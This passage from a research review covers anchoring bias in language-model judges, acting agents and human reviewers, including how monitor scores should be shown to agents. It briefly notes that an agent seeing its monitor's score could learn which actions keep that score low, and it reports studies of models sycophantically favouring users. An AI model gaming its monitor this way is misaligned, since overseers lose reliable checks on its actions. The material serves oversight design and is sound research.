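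The researchers tried the remedies on the 12 questions that included another player's prediction, because these had produced the strongest anchoring. The table gives the average anchoring index, calculated from the differences they report.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
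| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions helped noticeably. Even when told to ignore the forecast, the models followed it almost completely. This is the most telling failure, because a forecast should carry no weight once the user has asked the model to disregard it. Following a forecast can otherwise be reasonable, and the prompt for this remedy even described the forecaster as an expert.

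### Opposing anchors

Lou and Sun also tried showing GPT-4 both predictions at once. This remedy seemed to work well on the eight of 12 questions where one prediction was above the model's unanchored answer and the other was below it. On one of these questions, GPT-4 answered 3,078 without a prediction, about 2,695 or 3,738 with only one prediction, and 3,078 again with both.

In the other four questions, both predictions pulled in the same direction, and the remedy failed. GPT-4's unanchored answer to one question was 234,700. It answered about 522,600 with one prediction and 381,500 with the other. With both, it answered about 453,500, almost exactly halfway between those two answers. GPT-4 seems to have followed both predictions, so their effects cancelled out only when the predictions happened to lie on opposite sides of its unanchored answer.

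A developer can't cancel out an anchor with an opposing score without already knowing roughly what the unanchored answer would be. Suppose a judge model's context contains a prior score of 2.1, and the developer adds an invented score of 4.9 to balance it. If both scores influence the judge, its rating will move towards 3.5, whether the draft deserves 2 or 5. The average of several real forecasts from independent sources, however, may be informative.

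### Remedies on smaller models

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on two smaller models. These included telling the model to think carefully, supplying background facts, asking it to rethink its answer, and training it further on unanchored conversations. Their own proposal added a stage in which the model worked out how it would judge the question without a reference value, and only then gave a final answer. The table shows the share of questions that counted as anchored.

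| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated number | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background facts | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Further training | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
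| Independent criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Independent criteria halved the share of anchored comparison questions in Llama and reduced it somewhat in Qwen, but in both models more of the unrelated-number questions counted as anchored. Part of that increase may come from the measure, which counts any change in the answer, including random variation from an extra round of reasoning. The background facts could also contain numbers. For example, a question about plastic packaging came with the number of households in the UK, which may have changed the answer by informing it or by anchoring it.

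Huang and colleagues tried a method that chooses each token by contrasting the early layers with the final one, which might remove anchoring if it were confined to the early layers. The method lowered the share of anchored comparison questions by at most about 3 percentage points and did not reduce the effect of unrelated numbers. Further training was the only remedy that reduced that effect in both models. But the test used 40 questions with unrelated numbers, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and Llama's improvement amounts to one or two questions.

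### Does longer reasoning help?

The two reasoning models in the SynAnchors study had the lowest average anchoring indices, but they also differed from the others in size and training. A fairer test varies reasoning within one model or between closely related models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made this comparison using seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models chose options on a numbered scale in 30 management scenarios, five about anchoring and the rest about five other biases. The reasoning models could use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens to think, and Claude and GPT-5.1 also ran with thinking switched off.

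All seven models' answers shifted towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the scale's length, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Across all six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model.

The amount of reasoning varied less than the token limits did. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three limits, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest one. Only Claude adjusted its reasoning roughly as intended, but it averaged just 620 tokens when 8,192 were available. Only five of the 30 scenarios tested anchoring, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit specific to anchoring. The results are good evidence that a few hundred extra tokens of reasoning don't eliminate anchoring, but weaker evidence that reasoning has no effect on it.

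Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the total effect. With so few scenarios, even that reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Restating numbers is easy, but there is little reason to rely on it.

Results from other tasks are just as mixed. Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 follow prior scores more closely on the relativity summary, while extended reasoning reduced the influence of high opening offers on one of two models in the negotiation experiment. When a model reasons, it can find better information or examine the number's source, but it can also justify the number, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did for the $160 T-shirt.

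### Ignoring a number and never seeing it

An instruction to ignore a number leaves the number in the context. Its tokens still produce activations, which attention can carry to the positions where the model generates its answer. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said without the number and adjust its answer to match. Having a program delete the number before the model reads the prompt removes the need for this correction.

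Christian and Mazor (2026) measured the difference between these two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Their experiments concerned race, gender and users' opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about numbers. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. One version of each case left out the person's race and gender, and the others specified them. The researchers measured the distance between the answers with and without these details in log-odds, where a distance of 1 means the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

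| Instruction when race and gender were visible | GPT-4.1, distance from blind answer | Qwen2.5-7B, distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Answer only from a redacted version later in the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although most reduced the average differences between groups. The instructions also changed how readily the models answered "yes" overall, and a model can treat groups more equally while giving everyone worse answers. The warning to GPT-4.1 about prior scores had a similar side effect, raising the grade even when the prompt contained no score.

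The last row matters for agents that summarise their own history. The user told the model to consider only a clean version of the case, but the original was still in the context. A redacted copy is therefore not enough if the agent can still read the original.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had read only the redacted case. Both models usually adopted it, and their answers came closer to the blind ones than with no remedy. When the models had to request this check, they rarely did. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. Scores are easier to remove than signs of race and gender, since an ordinary program can delete a line such as "Prior score: 2.1" every time.

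In a second experiment, the models took sides in 60 disputes between the user and another person, and seeing a fresh copy's blind verdict didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict in 83% of cases when it favoured the user, but in 76% when it did not. A model that has read both the biasing information and the blind verdict can still override the verdict selectively. A developer could prevent this only by using the blind verdict as the result.

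Instructions can also make a model overcorrect. In the same disputes, GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but an instruction not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person. Recent models show a milder form of this. Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how 90 everyday situations had turned out, then asked them to set each outcome aside and estimate how likely it had been. People who know an outcome tend to rate it as too likely. The models instead rated the outcomes as less likely than they had without knowing them, by about 2 percentage points for Gemini at low reasoning effort and 4 points at high effort. The wording of the question may have caused some of this shift, but the instruction clearly did not return the models to the estimates they gave without knowing the outcomes.

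### Which remedies have held up

Removing the number is the only remedy that should work for every model and task, because a model can't anchor on a number that was never in its context. But removal also discards useful information when the number deserves some weight, as a market price or a reliable test result does.

No instruction has reliably reduced anchoring while the number remains in the context. The warning stopped GPT-4.1 from following the value of a prior score, but the instruction to ignore a forecast had almost no effect on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Reflection had little effect on those two models and increased anchoring on comparison questions in Qwen2.5-7B. Asking for independent criteria is more promising, though it helped only when the prompt asked for a comparison with the anchor. Jhang's five-estimate format didn't consistently reduce anchoring.

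Accurately describing where a number came from may work better than a general warning in the newest models, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the source into account in Jhang's anchoring experiment. A developer could label each prior score with the draft it belongs to and the grader's past accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested such labels on judge models, and most of the remedies above have been tested only on models at least one generation old.

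## What scores do to human reviewers

A person reviewing a case with a model's score on screen is in much the same position as a judge model with a prior score in its context. The reviewer may use the score as evidence, move too far towards it or copy it. They may also trust or distrust it because a machine produced it, which makes the effect of the number itself harder to isolate.

### Anchoring and over-reliance

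Automation bias, or over-reliance on automation, means following a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong. A reviewer may accept a false alarm or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Anchoring doesn't require trust in a machine, since a number from a colleague or a pair of dice can also cause it. A study can distinguish the two by showing everyone the same number and varying its stated source.

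Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

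When the 5 was too harsh, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from the AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the 5 was too lenient, the teachers' errors were larger, at 1.93 points if it came from a colleague and 1.81 if it came from the AI, but the label made no detectable difference.

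Special deference to machines therefore explains only a small part of the error. If the teachers would have given exactly 8 without a suggestion, those who saw the colleague's grade moved 1.38 of the 3 points towards it, a weight of 0.46, and the AI label added about 0.1 to that weight. But no group graded without a suggestion, so the teachers might have missed the fair grade anyway. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), a registered trial, includes teachers without AI and could supply this comparison.

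Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, and they gave these ratings only after choosing their grades. Both facts cast doubt on the researchers' explanation that the extra deference to harsh AI grades came mainly from the AI's perceived competence.

Even a complete version of this experiment would not fully isolate anchoring, since a teacher may have good reason to respect a colleague's grade. Isolating anchoring would require a third group who knew that the number was random, as in the dice experiment with German lawyers. Nobody appears to have tested AI-assisted review this way.

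### How far reviewers move

Researchers often measure a reviewer's response with the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between the reviewer's first estimate and the advice that the reviewer closes by moving towards the advice. The warranted-weight formula uses the same weight, so a value above zero is not in itself a mistake.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall. But at a rate of about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing an inaccurate AI estimate. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's number had almost as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate.

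Rosbach and colleagues treat the 7% as a measure of automation bias and the weight as a measure of anchoring. But both measure the same changes of mind in different ways, and neither shows why the experts made them. A colleague's estimate might have had just as much influence.

The weight probably overstates the AI's influence too. The experts examined every image afresh after two weeks, so their second estimates would have partly agreed with an accurate AI's even if they had ignored it, because both depend on the true percentage. Some of the 7% may also be the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice, which a second reading without AI would have measured.

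### Wrong scores and experience

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tests the closest medical equivalent to a risk score in an agent's context. In the study, 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation. The estimate either fitted the case or was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

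In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw 50 real mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Reviewers | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
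| Residents, early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but to different degrees. The advanced residents hardly reacted to wrong estimates, while very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. The written cases may have been easier because they described the findings in words, with no image to interpret. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists less suspicious. In the invented cases of cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one, though each figure is based on only 25 answers.

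Neither comparison shows how much harm a wrong score does on its own. A correct score may raise accuracy above what the reviewer would achieve alone, and a wrong one may lower it, so the difference in accuracy combines the two effects. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that includes the missing unaided baseline. Nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the markings but only 23% with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The groups were small, with 30 ratings each per condition.

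Professional experience may help only when it gives the reviewer an independent way to check the output. According to DHInsights, a health technology site, Viñas and colleagues gave doctors an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. The doctors could see which patients recovered but did not notice that the classification was wrong, and they did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study. Their medical training offered little help because the treatment was invented, so they had to learn from the outcomes.

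A warning seems to make people somewhat more alert to AI errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. The warning also reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias.

### Seeing the score before or after judging

If anchoring is the problem, a reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the score should be less affected by it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red flag if it was 60% or higher. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the same information and could revise their answers.

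| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

Both groups used the same AI and received the same description of it, so a difference in prior trust is an unlikely explanation. This makes the study better evidence of anchoring than a comparison of right and wrong scores would be. However, the study is small, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, since only 7% of the possible findings were present and someone who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

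The flags provide a further test because a finding with an AI confidence of 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one with 59%, but only the first was flagged. The group that saw the AI from the start was 24 percentage points more likely to identify findings just above the threshold than those just below it. The difference was 11 points in the other group, which had made almost all its diagnoses before seeing any flags. Much of that smaller difference probably reflects differences between the findings, which leaves an effect of roughly 13 points for the flag. The effect of seeing the AI first came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

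The radiologists who judged first largely ignored the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They may have become attached to their own number instead of the AI's. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so they also passed up good advice.

Later work suggests that this neglect is common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. The paper's figures imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong.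 The AI was right in 77% of cases, so advice helped on balance.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists make a similar mistake. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which makes agreement look like stronger confirmation than it is.

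Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers, and a second person decides if they disagree. The arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than advice across the ten datasets. Part of the advantage may come from the second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers only simulated the arrangement, by recombining answers from earlier experiments.

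When the AI was wrong, separate judgments were about 12 points less accurate than judgments made with its advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, apparently because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult. Judging separately removes the score's influence but not the mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share. Advice could be better if the AI were right much less often. On these figures, the two methods would be equally accurate if it were right about 53% of the time.

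### Time to disagree

The resource-rational account of anchoring implies that people with more time should move further from a wrong score. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this with 47 online participants who predicted whether students would pass a course. The participants practised first and read that the AI was 85% accurate. In some trials, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to see whether people would notice. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

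The benefit of extra time was much less clear in a second experiment with 479 people. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who judged alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. Among people who saw the AI's prediction, accuracy was 36.4% for those who had about 18 seconds and 37.5% for those who had 25. Also showing the 25-second group that the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 43.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss.

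Across all cases, people scored about 61% to 62% with or without the AI, and the AI alone scored 60%. An average score can therefore stay the same even when wrong predictions do serious harm, if correct ones bring an equal benefit.

Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, but this measure cannot distinguish anchoring from over-reliance. Participants had read that the AI was 85% accurate, although its predictions in the first experiment's test were right only 58% of the time. Someone who did not know the 85% figure was false could reasonably follow the AI.

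In the pathology experiment, time pressure also led reviewers to give the AI's estimates more weight, and it made the errors caused by wrong AI estimates larger but not more frequent. But Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure had no effect on ordinary anchoring questions. One explanation is that a deadline leaves reviewers less time to examine the case, which makes their own estimates less reliable and gives them reason to rely more on the AI's. Someone estimating the length of a river has nothing to examine, so extra time gives them no new information.

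### Faulty risk scores in child welfare

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions, unlike the experiments so far, in which no patient or student suffered from a bad decision. The decisions were made at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong, and the researchers later calculated the scores staff should have seen.

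The staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got the tool, but afterward their choices followed the risk score more closely. The share they investigated of the reports that the model placed in its highest-risk group rose from 58% to 71%.

The staff did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool marked reports for mandatory investigation and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. They investigated 66% of all marked reports, but 57% of those marked only because of the fault.

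The staff had information that many participants in experiments lack, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records in a database that the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the calls, the records and this experience all helped. New staff who had always worked with the score might not do as well.

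These results show that staff relied on other information as well as the score, but they don't rule out anchoring. A report with a true score of 18 and a displayed score of 12 probably sounded more serious than a typical report scored 12, so staff would investigate it more often even if the 12 had influenced them. Measuring that influence would require knowing what staff would have done with the correct score or no score. Workers may also go along with the mandatory mark to avoid asking a supervisor, rather than because of anchoring or trust in the machine.

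The study is still the best evidence that experienced staff can override a bad score when the stakes are real. How often they should override a score depends on the tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one comparison where a pretrial risk tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did alone. It also describes evidence that strict judges jail extra defendants at every level of risk, rather than mainly the most dangerous ones. A good score could reduce this inconsistency.

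### When a second opinion stops being a check

A score can make reviewers more consistent without making them more accurate. In Fogliato's experiment, the radiologists who saw the AI from the start agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49). People who see the same score may agree because of the score rather than the X-ray. But a shared score doesn't guarantee consistency. *Is a score enough?* points out that one radiologist may order a biopsy at a severity score that another considers harmless.

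The problem is more serious when an organisation uses human reviews to measure how good the AI is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. The model then scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. Its score was higher because it had influenced the labels used as the standard, much as a visible first grade influences a second judge.

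Some teams avoid this by hiding the model's answer at first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what short texts reveal about their writers and saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment. The model was still useful as a second check because it caught some examples that people had missed.

Reviewers can't reliably tell whether a score influenced them. In a trial at a large AI conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), most reviewers said that an AI-written review had not changed their evaluation of a paper. They may be right, but most of the German lawyers who threw loaded dice also said the result was irrelevant to the sentences they gave, even though it affected them.

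Comparing reviewers' work with and without AI is more informative. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where some doctors received an AI-written assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, and the two groups did not differ detectably in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the assessments, but weaker evidence about anchoring on scores, because the assessments were written text and a small shift in judgment might not show up in the notes.

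## How oversight tools should present scores

A developer can withhold a tool's score from the next reader, show it only after that reader has recorded a verdict, show it with its source and error rate, or replace it with a range or category. The right choice depends on the reader's job. A judge model usually provides a second opinion, which adds little if it repeats the first. An acting agent has to decide what to do next, so it needs all the reliable information it can get. A human reviewer may have either job.

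In the table, "inference" marks advice that no experiment has tested directly on that kind of reader.

| Option | Judge model | Acting agent | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the score | Best default | Reasonable if a program acts on the score instead (inference) | Best when the review is meant to check the score |
| Show it after a recorded verdict | Promising if the first verdict stays on file | Agent may cling to its answer or drop it too easily (inference) | Weaker pull, but people may ignore good scores |
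| Show it with source and error rate | May help newer models (inference) | Likely to help with some models only (inference) | Stated confidence did not prevent over-reliance |
| Replace it with a range or category | Wrong categories also pull | Little benefit likely (inference) | Ranges pulled about as strongly as single numbers |

### Judge models

Withholding a prior score from a judge model has little downside because the program that runs the pipeline still has the score and can compare or combine the two grades later. Yang recommends a similar default for models that look for errors, which is to leave the expected number of errors out of the prompt unless the test is about the effect of such numbers. Following this advice takes care because hints can enter a prompt as part of the task description. In Yang's example, a 2024 contest on correcting clinical notes, the prompt for the GPT-4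 baseline stated that each note had at most one error. One team also gave its model another model's guess about where the error was.

Withholding a score is harder to justify when the earlier grader knew something the judge can't find out, such as whether a program ran. The developer can then pass on the test result and leave out the grade. This is an inference, but a test result gives the judge evidence that a bare score of 2.1 doesn't.

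Showing the score after the judge has committed to a verdict may also work. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models choose between two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers then swapped the labels and let the judges revise their verdicts. Judges with a plain prompt changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

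The rate fell to between 5 and 22% when the judges first had to write notes on each criterion, quoting the texts, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Scoring by the same criteria without fixed notes made almost no difference, so the fixed notes seem to have caused the drop. But the judges could already see the labels when they wrote their notes, so their verdicts were not independent. The labels also named an author instead of giving a score, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. A developer who tries this method with prior scores should have the judge write its notes and first grade before it sees a prior score, and keep that first grade on file.

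Showing a score's source and error rate could help newer judges weight it appropriately, but the second grade would still depend on the first. Using categories instead of numbers may not prevent anchoring either, since wrong labels also swayed GPT-4.1 in the compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

### Acting agents

Withholding a reliable score from an agent can lead to worse actions, because the agent often acts directly on its own judgment. Suppose an agent's risk estimates are typically off by 20 points and a monitor's by 10, and their errors are unrelated. If the agent gave the monitor's score its warranted weight of 0.8, its typical error would be about 8.9 points, compared with 20 if it never saw the score.

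A developer can avoid much of this loss by having ordinary code act on the score, for example by pausing any action rated above 80. The agent then doesn't see the score, so it can't anchor on it and has less opportunity to learn which actions keep its score low. But a rule like this can only stop or allow an action. An agent that has to find a safer plan needs to know what was wrong with the first one, so the monitor's reasons may be more useful than the score. This is all inference, since no published experiment appears to have compared these arrangements.

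If the agent records its own estimate before it sees the score, its response to the score can depend heavily on whether that estimate stays visible. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was much less willing to change its first answer when it could still see it. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser's answer was blank. A visible first estimate may therefore protect an agent from a bad score, but it will also make the agent less likely to correct its own mistakes. The experiment used two-option questions, so the results may not apply to an agent that is choosing an action.

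A line such as "Risk: 70, typical error 20 points" adds only a few tokens and gives the agent part of the information it needs to weigh the score. Whether the agent will use that information depends on the model. Bakshi and colleagues' note about unreliable answers hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol, although it did affect four other models. A team should therefore test the wording on the model it intends to use.

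A range such as 60 to 80 also shows the agent that the score is imprecise. But when models read a marker's position as an interval, many of their answers were exactly the interval's midpoint, so they may treat a range as a single number. A category removes detail and creates a jump at its boundary. For example, FlexGuard's bands put scores of 60 and 61 in different categories, although the difference means almost nothing.

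### Human reviewers

For people, the most useful display may be one that shows the evidence for a verdict but not the verdict itself. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who fact-checked AI-written sentences. One group worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of an AI assistant's output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

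People who worked alone were right 71.3% of the time on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and 61.5% of the time on those it had judged wrongly. When people saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. The first increase was clear, but the second could be due to chance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence did even better when the assistant was right (84%), but significantly worse than people who worked alone when it was wrong.

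The confidence figure was fairly accurate, and participants had read that they could treat it as the chance that the assistant was right. But seeing the assistant's verdict and confidence level, even without any reasoning, made participants less accurate on the sentences that the assistant had got wrong. This discouraging result comes from the closest available test of showing people a verdict with its error rate.

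In a later round, after participants had gained practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. People without help were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

Withholding the score also has a drawback for people. In the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an evaluation researcher accepts that grading before seeing the score removes anchoring, but objects that it leaves graders without support in the hard task of scoring long answers against complex criteria. Two people may interpret the criteria differently or overlook different facts. The researcher proposes that experts list the facts a good answer should contain, and that a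 model then check large numbers of answers for them. The experts still make the important judgment, without a machine score to anchor on.

Showing the score only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict weakens its influence, perhaps too much, because the radiologists who diagnosed dogs before seeing the AI's assessment largely ignored it afterwards.

Ranges seem to anchor judgments about as strongly as single numbers. In four experiments, *The Interval Anchoring Effect* compared point anchors ("higher or lower than $1,000?") with ranges ("within $800–1,200?"). Both strongly affected people's answers, and their effects didn't differ significantly. This gives a designer little reason to expect a range to remove the anchoring effect, though it doesn't prove that ranges and single numbers anchor equally strongly. A range may still be worth showing because it indicates how precise the score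 is. Categories can also sway judgments, as the red flags in the study of dog X-rays appear to have done for findings just above the cut-off.

A tool can also show more than one possible answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's main answer was right. When the main answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

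### Combining verdicts outside the model

A program can use a monitor's score without letting it influence the second evaluator. The monitor and the second evaluator judge the case separately, and the program combines their verdicts by a fixed rule, such as a weighted average for numeric verdicts. The team can set the weight from past outcomes and change it if the monitor improves. If a model reads the score instead, the team doesn't control how much weight the score gets, and that weight may vary with the wording of the prompt.

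For yes-or-no verdicts, the rule can determine whether the AI's answer or the human one is used. Jain and colleagues had their AI rate each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. The most common rating became its verdict, and the share of valid ratings that agreed became its confidence. People rated the same sentences without seeing the AI's ratings, verdicts or confidence. The program used the AI's verdict if the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's verdict otherwise.

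The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6%, but the combination was right on 89.3%. The gain came entirely from the 280 sentences that the rule gave to people, where the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30 more correct verdicts

Thirty sentences are about 1.6% of 1,918, which matches the improvement. The real gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

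The combination reached 91.3% when a later group of people could see the AI's search results and quotations. Practice may explain part of that increase, since the combination reached 90.3% in the final round with people who had no help.

Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a much wider range of tasks, including answering exam questions, working with long documents and detecting deception. The best rule was right on 69.3% of 952 test questions, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%.

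The rule failed for two reasons. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right only 28.4% of the time and the model was right 37.7% of the time, so handing those questions to people would usually have made the result worse. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Specialists might have done better than the online participants. A fixed rule helps only if there is a reliable way to identify the cases the first evaluator is likely to get wrong, and if the second evaluator does better on those cases.

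Combining scores also requires two full evaluations of at least some cases. A fixed weight can't adjust for unusual circumstances, such as a monitor that has read the wrong file.

### What guides and products recommend

Published advice mostly concerns human review. Arize's *Evaluator best practices* recommends testing a judge model on 20 to 100 examples that people have already labelled. Labelling first keeps the judge's grades from influencing the labels.

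Centaur Labs' *Create Prelabels* warns that people may accept wrong labels that a model has filled in. It still recommends such labels when the model is mostly right, because small corrections may take less time than labeling from scratch. It also suggests measuring the model's accuracy by comparing its output with the corrected labels. This is risky because labels the model has influenced make it look more accurate than it is.

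Review tools differ in what they show. Label Studio, a program for labelling data, has a setting that shows a model's predictions to annotators and copies them into each new annotation. LangChain's *Annotation queues* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the setting that displays existing feedback on an agent's work belongs to an older layout that is off by default.

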